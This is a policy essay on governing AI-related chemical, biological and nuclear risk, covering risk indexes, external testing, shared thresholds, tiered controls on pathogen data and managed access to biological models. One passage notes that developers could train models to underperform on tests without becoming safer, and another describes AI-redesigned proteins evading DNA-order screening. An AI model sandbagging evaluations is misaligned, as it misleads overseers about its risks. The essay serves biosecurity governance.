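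Including availability makes sense for finding the tools that need attention today, but it would cause problems if governments used the colour to decide who may have a tool. Once developers restricted a Red tool, its availability score would fall and it might turn Amber, which would seem to justify releasing it again. Access rules therefore need a separate capability score, whatever scale they use. NTI, for example, has proposed a scale of four risk levels for biological models.

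Manlangit and colleagues also point out that the Index does not name the tools it rated. Naming them would help people looking for a dangerous tool, but withholding the names prevents independent biologists from challenging a rating. RAND plans a compromise in the Index's continuously updated successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will give the public summaries and trusted government users the detailed assessments. Developers will also get a calculator for rating their own tools, though RAND says the calculator will not function as a safety certificate.

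Scoring biological tools and general-purpose models separately may miss what they can do together. AI agents, which are general-purpose models that plan and carry out multi-step work using other software, can operate biological tools for people who lack the skill to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or planning, and sets aside many that only classify or check data. The two categories also overlap, because general-purpose models can be specialised for biology. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by giving GPT-5.5 additional training for the life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the model met the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry but not its Critical threshold. A shared scheme would have to test models and tools together as well as separately.

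### Who checks the companies' tests

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. The main government testers are CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Both have agreements with developers to examine models before release. In late 2024 the two institutes, CAISI then under another name, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on biology and other subjects. Government testers can check a model for dangerous knowledge and separately try to defeat its safeguards, but the company usually decides whether to release it.

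That arrangement has become less comfortable for American companies. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models, then set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google has since voluntarily given the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, but after the June suspension a company may not feel entirely free to refuse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test its Astra model, although those tests concern hacking.

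Governments have to keep some CBRN tests classified. A good test of nuclear knowledge needs questions about the steps where people trying to build a weapon get stuck, and the questions alone would reveal which steps those are. The correct answers may also be state secrets. An attacker could also learn from detailed results which model to use and what to ask it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has therefore tested Anthropic's models itself. It also gave the company a list of warning signs that staff without access to the secrets could use. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that detects worrying nuclear conversations.

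Keeping the tests secret makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. A competitor, a university or a foreign government may learn that a model passed without learning what the test involved. Scientists with security clearances from several institutions could review the methods. An agency could also publish how many tests it ran and which stages of weapon development they covered, without revealing the questions.

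Unclassified testing by outsiders has different problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as external evaluators of the model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and was not paid. It looked at whether the model speeds up AI research, not at CBRN risk, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all of this, but a reader who knew only that outsiders had tested the model might assume the testing was much broader.

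Evaluators embedded in a company could follow a model through training and read internal results that are left out of system cards. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. For CBRN risk, the value of these pledges will depend on whether the evaluators include people who understand weapons, whether they can examine the threshold decision, and whether they can publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

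### Should everyone use the same thresholds?

Common thresholds would make it harder for companies to lower their standards together. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. If one company releases a more dangerous model, the others can argue that their own models add little to the risk. A common threshold would stay the same regardless of what competitors release. It would also let DNA manufacturers, universities and foreign regulators understand a label without studying each company's framework.

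The objection is that nobody yet knows where to set the threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) described research on AI and biological risk as nascent, often speculative and limited in method, and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. Those models are now far out of date, and some of the team worked for Cohere, which sells models and has an interest in light rules. The paper's criticism of the methods has held up better. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can get past DNA manufacturers' screening, because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work biologically. A precise threshold would also give a false impression of accuracy when three chemists assess the same model and one of them finds it useless.

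Standard tests also give every company the same blind spots. If every company had to pass the same virology test, they might all neglect chemical weapons, a gap that Hersman and Nelson criticise in current practice. Developers could also train their models to do badly on the test without making them safer. A test written into law or a treaty may take years to remove, though benchmarks can stop being useful within months. Partly for such reasons, Anthropic's current framework puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a single threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to the notes in *Section 2*.

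The objection is convincing against permanent test scores but much weaker against common definitions. Companies could agree now on who counts as a novice, what baseline to use, how many casualties make an attack catastrophic and which stages of weapon development a test must cover. Disagreement over these choices is a large part of why current results are hard to compare, and Gupta and colleagues recommend making them before a study begins. Companies could also report their results in the same form. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no company's report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reporting template that NTI's evaluation group is planning could help, and companies could use it without accepting the same threshold.

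Thresholds could be shared but provisional. A joint body might set one for 12 months, publish its reasons and require a new decision before the threshold expires. Until then, a company whose model came close to the threshold would apply the safeguard even if the evidence was mixed, much as Anthropic already does with CB-1. Legitimate researchers could lose access to a model that later turned out to be harmless, so they should have a say in the review.

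## Sorting sensitive data and restricting access to it

A threshold applies to a model that is already trained. If the developer has published the weights, restricting the model achieves little. Governments could act earlier, on the data that a developer needs to train a dangerous model. This matters most for biological AI tools because, as Chan and colleagues point out, models trained on biological data cannot assess intent or refuse a request.

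The most detailed proposal of this kind is Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which would sort pathogen data into five tiers. A group led by Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, published it in February 2026 as a four-page policy forum in the journal *Science* and as a longer technical paper. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was the senior scientist.

The idea came out of a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since biologists gathered at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. At the anniversary meeting, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) presents the five tiers as a way to design those controls, although Axios'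 *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the researchers as endorsing the framework itself. The endorsement is therefore good evidence that many scientists accept some restrictions, but weaker evidence that they accept these five tiers.

In Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield explains the reason for restricting data rather than models. Regulating biological models would be difficult because they are becoming cheap to build and many groups can build them. The most worrying data comes from laboratory experiments that take money and expertise, and relatively few laboratories do them.

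### The five tiers

| Tier | Data covered, in general terms | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | Data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of animal viruses with pandemic potential, such as which species they can infect | Identity accreditation |
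| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on virus variants with traits more dangerous than those found in nature | Pre-screening |

Each tier adds controls to those of the tier below. Managed access means letting in only users who meet stated criteria. For BDL-1, this would involve little more than requiring an account, logging downloads and limiting their size. BDL-2 would also require identity checks, and the data might carry a hidden watermark so that officials could trace a leak. BDL-3 users would also have to explain what the data is for and get approval. Bloomfield and colleagues do not define pre-screening, but it presumably means vetting people before they can apply to use the data.

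The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. An experiment in a laboratory with modest physical precautions could produce BDL-4 data.

All four restricted tiers concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins falls into BDL-0 by default, even though some of them have a long history as weapons. They are left out because the tiers concentrate on pandemics, and most toxins and many bacterial agents don't spread from person to person. The tiers therefore share the bias towards pandemics that Hersman and Nelson criticise in AI companies' tests.

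In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would be BDL-0 and that the top two tiers would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer. She says there are no figures to base this on because nobody tracks such datasets comprehensively. The 99% is also a poor measure of the burden on virologists, because public archives hold petabytes of raw sequences from every kind of organism, and a tiny share of that volume could include most of what a particular virology laboratory produces. BDL-1 alone would cover new genome sequences of nearly any virus that infects an animal or a plant.

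### What happened when developers left viral data out

The case for the tiers depends on whether withholding data limits what a model can do. EvolutionaryScale trained one version of its protein model ESM3 with data on viral proteins and another without it. The second version did noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses, such as predicting what a viral protein does. Because the company compared two versions of the same model on the same tasks, this is fairly good evidence that the missing data caused the drop.

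The team behind Evo 2 trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people. When the researchers tested it on proteins from human viruses, its scores for different mutations did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked, although it made useful predictions for bacterial and human proteins. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when researchers prompted the model to generate the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA.

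*The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) concludes that removing the sequences weakened Evo 2. That is probably right, but the Evo 2 team did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so some of the weakness could in principle come from human viruses being hard to predict.

A later experiment makes that explanation less likely. Some of the scientists behind the BDL proposal fine-tuned the published Evo 2 model, training it further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. They then tested it on other such sequences that they had left out of the training. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next in a sequence, was lower than the original model's. It was also better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

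These were all computer tests, so they do not show how much the data would help someone design a working human virus. But the fine-tuning result does show that a cautious developer can achieve only so much alone, because anyone who downloads the weights can restore some of the missing ability if the excluded data is still on the internet. Developers also have no agreed list of what to exclude. Pannu told Axios that some make their "best guess" and leave viral data out voluntarily.

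### Could a model work around the gap?

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers assume a model's abilities will stay close to the information in its training data. They expect functional data to matter most, meaning data from experiments that link a virus's genes to what the virus does. They argue that living cells and bodies are so complicated that it is hard to predict from a genome alone how easily a virus will spread or how ill it will make people.

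But several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus reproduces, from sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would need revision if future models can generalise from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, which the tiers leave open or nearly open. Trump and colleagues write that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced capabilities. The review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that excluding pathogen data would limit dangerous capabilities much, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

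Excluding data may also make models worse at useful work. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the main option is to drop large amounts of data, while the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous general collections. Evo 2 partly eases this concern because it remained competitive on other tasks. It would still be a poor starting point for a team designing a vaccine against a human virus, which is why the BDL proposal gives legitimate researchers a way to access the data.

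The existing experiments mostly support the lowest restricted tier. The ESM3 and Evo 2 experiments tested removing viral proteins and genomes, which are BDL-1 material, and the fine-tuning experiment put sequences back. None isolated the functional data that would face the strictest controls. The reasoning behind BDL-3 and BDL-4 is plausible, but someone needs to train otherwise identical models with and without functional data before governments treat it as established. Bloomfield and colleagues call for this kind of systematic test.

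### Inside a trusted research environment

For BDL-3 and BDL-4, the proposal relies on trusted research environments, secure computing facilities where researchers bring their code to the data and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way. OpenSAFELY in England, for example, lets them analyse patient records without ever seeing the records themselves. For a scientist who wanted to train a model on restricted viral data, the process would go roughly like this:

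1. The scientist and their university sign an agreement that limits the data to a stated purpose. Some facilities also require training in biosecurity.
2. The facility grants access only to the data that the project needs. Where possible it supplies summaries or derived features in place of raw sequences.
3. The scientist logs in with more than one form of identification and submits code. The code runs on isolated machines that accept no incoming internet connections, and the facility controls which software they can install.
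4. The facility logs every job and watches for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in the amount of data someone uses.
5. Staff check the results before release. They look for dangerous sequences, usable laboratory protocols and advice on improving a pathogen.
6. If the scientist trained a model on highly hazardous data, its raw weights stay inside.

Keeping the weights inside is essential because a model trained on BDL-4 data could still have the dangerous ability after it leaves. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that sharing such a model publicly would make the data controls pointless.

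Health facilities show that secure analysis can work at scale, but not that it can work for training large AI models. Training needs far more computing power, which the facility might have to rent from a large cloud company. Checking the results is also harder, because staff in a pathogen facility would have to recognise a dangerous design, possibly one that no one has seen before, while staff in a health facility mainly look for anything that could identify a patient.

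Some of the security tools are not ready either. The technical paper's controls for BDL-3 include confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from a system's administrators. But the paper says that using it to mask sensitive data durably throughout a research process "may be very difficult or impossible". Watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits a sequence. Identifying users by how they type and move a cursor would require months of tracking each person. A first version of the scheme would therefore have to rely mostly on older methods, such as logs, hardware keys, contracts and human reviewers.

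### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules for sorting datasets into tiers. The board would specify which virus families, traits under study and quantities of data put a dataset in each tier, in enough detail that a scientist could apply the rules without much judgement.

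The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool that the board provides. This would settle where the data will go before anyone can share them. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board or some of its members would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. A scientist who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent body.

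Each of these features responds to a problem with earlier American rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has often overseen research that it also funds, and has delegated much of that oversight to committees at the universities that receive the money. The NIH's committees on access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to appeal. Many research rules apply only to people with government grants. Pannu describes private laboratories as a blind spot, so the board's rules would cover privately funded scientists too.

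Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older policies for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, but their own definitions of the four restricted tiers use the same vague phrase for what an AI system might learn from data. They recognise that the definitions are preliminary, and the board's first job would be to replace them with more objective ones. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset in different tiers.

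If Congress did not act quickly, the NIH could introduce an early version by attaching conditions to its grants, as it has done for research on human subjects and genetic engineering. But an NIH rule would not cover privately funded laboratories.

### Releasing data during an outbreak

Public health agencies need data fastest when a dangerous virus is spreading, so the proposal calls for governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) questions whether a panel could do this in time. A researcher shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun to respond. Moderna and BioNTech were using early data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how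 the virus entered cells and evaded antibodies might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to release it before knowing how serious the outbreak was, and possibly before the panel first met.

The genome would have been a minor problem, because new viral sequences are BDL-1 and creating an account takes little time. Data from before the outbreak is a harder problem. Pannu credits the fast vaccine design partly to years of research on the earlier SARS virus, which had shown that the spike protein was important. An exception that covered only the pathogen causing the outbreak might leave data on its relatives restricted.

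Governments could reduce the delay by deciding in advance which events would open access. For example, when a health authority confirmed a cluster of human cases, accredited researchers everywhere could automatically gain access to restricted data on that virus and its close relatives. The board would then have to justify closing access again. Opening the data to accredited researchers first would be safer than publishing it, since nobody can recall a public file if the outbreak turns out to be small.

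### An invented example: sorting 100 datasets

The technical paper gives no estimates of staff time or delay, so all the numbers in the table are invented. They describe a hypothetical consortium of several universities and a vaccine company that studies respiratory infections in people and livestock and plans to produce 100 datasets. The hours cover classification, review and setting up the controls. The wait is the time before an outside researcher can start using the data.

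| Tier | Datasets | Staff hours per dataset | Total staff hours | Wait for an outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | 70 | 0.5 | 35 | None |
| BDL-1 | 15 | 4 | 60 | 1 day |
| BDL-2 | 8 | 15 | 120 | 2 weeks |
| BDL-3 | 5 | 60 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| BDL-4 | 2 | 150 | 300 | 12 weeks |
| All | 100 | | 815 | |

The consortium would spend 815 hours on the scheme, or about half of one person's working year. The seven datasets in the top two tiers would take almost three-quarters of that time. Most of the scientists would spend half an hour with a classification tool.

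If vague rules led a nervous committee to move ten of the BDL-1 datasets up to BDL-3, the total would rise to 1,375 hours, and outsiders would wait six weeks for data they could otherwise have used the next day. Scientists who face arbitrary delays have a reason to describe their data as harmless, so guaranteed deadlines and appeals are worth having even if security is the only concern.

### Objections and replies

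Many scientists object to restrictions on principle. According to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, the WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and critics fear that controls would slow research and international collaboration. Careers also depend on openness. In the post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an academic who serves on promotion committees points out that they reward open code and open models and mostly would not value a managed release. The comment is about AI tools, but a scientist who restricts access to a dataset would probably face the same problem.

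Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the great majority of data would stay open, and that controlling the most sensitive data makes it safer to publish models openly. They also expect researchers to benefit, because biological data is often scattered and in incompatible formats, and a shared facility could bring it together. Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, similarly argue that tiered data-sharing systems would give AI developers better data while protecting the riskiest part. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, also proposes managed access to remedy the fragmentation of American data. The argument is persuasive if the facilities are good. Pannu says that researchers have been unhappy with some government-run facilities, and she would prefer universities or large collaborations to build them to government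 standards.

Cost is a serious obstacle because a small laboratory could not afford to build a secure facility with enough computing power for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with usage fees supporting its operation. They do not say how much it would cost. If Congress passed the rules without the money, well-funded institutions could comply and small ones might have to stop doing the research.

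Much dangerous information, including the smallpox genome, is already public. The proposal covers only new data because Pannu considers it impossible to remove that information from the internet. She argues that the largest collections of functional data do not exist yet. Governments and philanthropies are starting to pay for them because AI has made them valuable, so there is still time to decide how to store them. This is a good reason to act early, but the benefit depends on how much a model can learn from data that is already public, which nobody has measured.

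Laboratories could also move their data collection to countries with looser rules. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar. They expect governments to see a shared interest, because a pandemic virus would also threaten the country that released it. The United States could still achieve a lot alone at first, because American laboratories generate most of the high-tier data, as Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) observe in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*. That advantage would shrink if strict rules drove the work abroad, so the United States has a reason to keep the restricted tiers narrow.

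### Nuclear and chemical information

BDLs would leave data open unless a rule restricts it, whereas American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret by default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their key materials is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government has claimed that the rule covers even ideas that private citizens work out for themselves.

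Courts have barely tested that claim. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Even a very strict law could not keep the information secret once several people had worked it out independently.

Secrecy by default was feasible for nuclear weapons because governments produced most of the knowledge in their own laboratories from the start. When secrets leaked, the scarcity of nuclear material limited the damage. Virology developed in universities and hospitals that publish their findings, and doctors need those findings during outbreaks. The BDL proposal could not sensibly adopt secrecy by default, but like nuclear law, it covers private as well as government work.

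Chemical data is mostly open. Chemists publish the structures and toxic effects of a great many compounds, and poison centres, regulators and employers use this information to protect people. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts making and using chemicals as weapons and requires countries to declare certain activities, but it does not require them to keep toxicity data secret. American export controls cover some technical knowledge about making controlled chemicals, though they generally exempt published information.

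BDLs for chemistry would therefore achieve less. The researchers who redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity had trained it on molecules from a public database, and such databases have been accumulating for decades. Governments could still restrict unusually dangerous new datasets, but controlling precursors and equipment remains more practical. For radiological weapons, the sensitive information is mainly where radioactive sources are and how their owners guard them. Regulators already restrict some of those security details, and AI developers have little legitimate reason to train on them.

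## Deciding who may use specialised biological models

Rules about data do not settle who may use the models trained on it. A developer whom NTI interviewed described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data, which suggests that a model trained on restricted data needs restrictions too. But blocking all access to such models would be wasteful, because vaccine designers and public health agencies are among those who want to use them.

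In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a compromise based on two principles. Access should become stricter as a tool's risk rises, and security should not shut out scientists with a legitimate use for the tool, including those at poor or little-known institutions. Carter and Butchello interviewed developers and funders who had restricted their own tools or considered doing so, then took comments from a wider group of biologists, AI developers and biosecurity specialists.

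### Four risk levels and two kinds of access

The framework has separate rules for handing over a whole model and for letting someone use it through an API. The table lists both sets, with simplified versions of Carter and Butchello's examples.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | All users | All users |
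| 2 (low) | Handles proteins or genomes from across the living world, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

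From level 2 upwards, the rule for API access is the same as the rule for the full model one level lower, so a developer who keeps the model on a server can in effect treat it as one level less risky.

A model consists of code, training data and weights, and a developer can release some of these without the others. Code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge what is new about a method. Code and training data let a skilled team rebuild the model if it can afford the computing, so withholding only the weights gives some protection to a model that is very expensive to train but hardly any to a cheap one. Releasing the weights and code together gives others the finished model.

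Only level 1 tools would be fully available to everyone, which is stricter than current practice. Anyone can already download Evo 2, for instance, although it resembles the level 2 example and laboratory work on viruses it helped to design might raise its level.

The levels are vague. Carter and Butchello list three factors that should raise a tool's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms. Yet their level 2 example works across many organisms, while their level 3 example works for only one virus. The narrower tool may deserve the higher level because it designs variants that evade immunity, but two careful developers could easily weigh the factors differently. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point and recommend the scoring rubric behind the Global Risk Index.

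Developers would mostly rate their own tools, and a developer who wants to publish openly has a reason to choose level 1. Carter and Butchello would prefer biosecurity experts to take part in the assessment but recognise that many developers have no access to them.

### Why a full release needs stricter checks

Researchers may discover a year after a model's release that it is good at something dangerous. If people use the model only through an API, the host can switch off that function the same day. If people have downloaded it, the developer can ask them to delete it, but some will have copied it or passed it on, and the people the developer most needs to reach are the least likely to reply. Carter and Butchello conclude that once a developer has openly shared every component, some version of the model will probably always be available.

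A technically capable user can also remove built-in screening or watermarks from a downloaded model. An API keeps these safeguards in place and lets the host look for unusual use. Even counting queries helps, because the host can ask unusually heavy users for more information. Basic checks on users might also stop AI agents from operating the tool without anyone's knowledge.

The host of a model can accept less evidence about users at the start because it can correct a mistake later. With a full release, the check on the user is almost the only protection.

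APIs can also support openness. Few biologists have the hardware or programming skill to run a large model themselves, so a downloadable model can be useless to most of them. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design developers, reported that tools on web servers reached more users because the servers supplied the computing. It also credited the open sharing of code and weights with widening access. Google DeepMind uses both approaches for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Anyone can use a version of it online, while academics and other non-commercial users can download the weights.

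How much an API reduces risk depends on what the host can recognise. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that keyword filters and output checks work poorly for biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They would put more effort into checking users, with three tiers modelled on the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. If they are right, the weakest part of NTI's table is API access at level 2, which is open to all users. The host might notice a strange pattern of requests there but not know who was making them. Requiring a confirmed email address would be an easy improvement, but it would do little to stop a determined user.

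Some scientists will still need the full model, perhaps to reproduce a result, adapt the model or keep unpublished designs off someone else's server. Some APIs meet part of this need by letting users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Carter and Butchello want hosts to accept peer review and reproducibility, whenever possible, as legitimate reasons for full access.

### Checking users, level by level

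The host first checks for institutional affiliation. It confirms an email address or phone number automatically and looks for a link to a university, company or other group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address would usually be enough. Someone without one could explain their affiliation, and the host could look up an unfamiliar institution online. Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought this would add little burden, because scientists already register in much the same way to use GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes.

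For people who must also have a reason to use the tool, the host would verify their identity and their place in the scientific community. It could hold a video call or check a passport, then look for publications, conference talks or an employer whose work fits the request. It might also require a short course on preventing misuse. Under the strictest check, users would also need a specific project. The host would read the grant documents or project plan, confirm that the institution supports the project, and might contact a colleague who knows about it.

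Even this is less than DNA manufacturers often do when a customer orders something that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. They may ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are reasonable for software because it supplies a design rather than physical material. That reasoning would not apply to a tool connected to laboratory robots, which they say may need additional oversight.

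The licence for a model has to match the checks on its users. Under the framework, people with a level 2 model could pass it only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and people with a level 3 or 4 model could not pass it on at all. Signing an agreement probably makes an honest scientist more careful than ticking a box online, but it would not stop a thief. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that developers could also keep the riskiest weights on protected servers that prevent downloading, much like the trusted research environments proposed for data.

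Biohub, a biological research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, already runs a simple version of these checks. Scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform fill in a short form, the *Request for Research Access*, and a review may take up to 30 days.

The same approach could work for some chemical tools. Carter and Butchello's misuse scenarios include the design of toxic small molecules, which overlaps with chemical weapons. Nuclear engineering has a much older precedent. A centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States licenses many of the programs that simulate radiation and checks applicants before sending them the software.

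### An invented example: 10,000 applicants

No host has published error rates for checks of this kind, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 people who apply to use a model, five want to cause harm. The check stops 80% of these five and wrongly refuses 3% of everyone else.

| | Malicious applicants | Legitimate applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 5 | 9,995 |
| Refused | 4 | about 300 |
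| Admitted | 1 | about 9,695 |

The check does well by most standards. One applicant in 2,000 is malicious, compared with about one in 9,700 of the users who are approved. But the host also refuses 75 legitimate scientists for every attacker it stops, so almost 99% of refusals are mistakes. A refusal alone is therefore a poor reason to conclude that an applicant has bad intent.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the tool is. If the one remaining attacker could do only slight harm with it, 300 refusals would be hard to justify. If the tool were very dangerous, even one attacker might be too many, and the host would need a stricter check or a different form of access. This supports NTI's decision to leave low-risk tools open and keep the demanding checks for a few.

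Appeals could correct many of the mistaken refusals. If reviewers overturned 90% of them, 270 scientists would gain access and 30 would remain excluded. But if one of the four refused attackers also won an appeal, the number of attackers with access would double from one to two. Reviewers should therefore ask for new evidence, such as confirmation from a colleague, rather than reread the same form more sympathetically. Applicants also need to know why they were refused so that they can tell what evidence would help.

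An attacker could also apply elsewhere. If the four attackers the first host refused applied to a second host with an equally good but separate check, on average almost one more would get in. This favours a few shared platforms over dozens of developers each running their own check, although a shared platform that wrongly refused a legitimate scientist would shut them out of more tools.

Even with an average error rate of 3%, the check could be seriously unfair to some applicants. Suppose that 1,000 of the legitimate applicants work at new or poorly funded institutions and that the check wrongly refuses 15% of them, or 150 people. The other 150 mistaken refusals would fall among nearly 9,000 scientists at better-known institutions, so fewer than 2% of that group would be wrongly refused.

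This kind of gap is likely because the evidence reviewers look for is easier to get at a rich university. A young company may have no publications, and a small laboratory may use ordinary commercial email accounts. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against people at such places, particularly in the Global South. Several of their interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person as well as software to evaluate the evidence. Human reviewers have biases too, so hosts should also publish refusal rates by country and type of institution.

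Even if a check stopped 80% of attackers, it might remove much less than 80% of the danger. The attackers most likely to pass are those with a real job in a laboratory, and they are also more likely to know how to use what they get.

### How Microsoft and IBBIS released a sensitive study

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann discovered a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study that followed, which *Science* published in October 2025. The team used AI tools to redesign hazardous proteins and found that the screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. They then helped to develop patches that greatly improved detection.

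The updated software still missed a small fraction of the versions, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) notes that nobody made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

Publishing the study was harder than fixing the software. Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had patched the original weakness within a week or two. The team then spent 18 months to nearly two years deciding what to publish. A government biosecurity adviser had suggested that they not distribute the early findings, while other experts told them that nobody could build better defences without the details. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for others to reproduce.

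At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the study, said that its reviewers' opinions followed their own tolerance for risk. The most cautious could have outsized influence, he said, because information was removed until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale, the developer of the protein model ESM3, had an easier time with its reviewers, whom it had asked to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside imagined ones. The clearer instructions probably helped, though the two cases are not directly comparable, since one was a protein model and the other a study of a security flaw.

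The solution was to publish the paper and let scientists apply for the sensitive material through IBBIS, the biosecurity foundation. The researchers sorted that material into three tiers: the first contains the redesigned sequences, the second adds the screening software's results on them, and the third contains the code. For each tier, they asked whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier than public tools already make it.

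Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how access works. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides. Successful applicants sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it. The material can be declassified if the risk declines, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely.

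Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and another of the study's authors, told the podcast that applicants the committee refuses get a list of reasons and can appeal by replying if they think these are wrong. IBBIS expects to admit most applicants, so it concentrated on defining what would rule someone out, which is sensible when nearly all applicants are honest.

*Science* accepted that readers would have to apply for some of the data and code they needed to reproduce the work. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for such a purpose. Alexanian says the published paper contained much more information than the preprint of December 2024. Managed access made this research more open, because the realistic alternative was to withhold the details from everyone.

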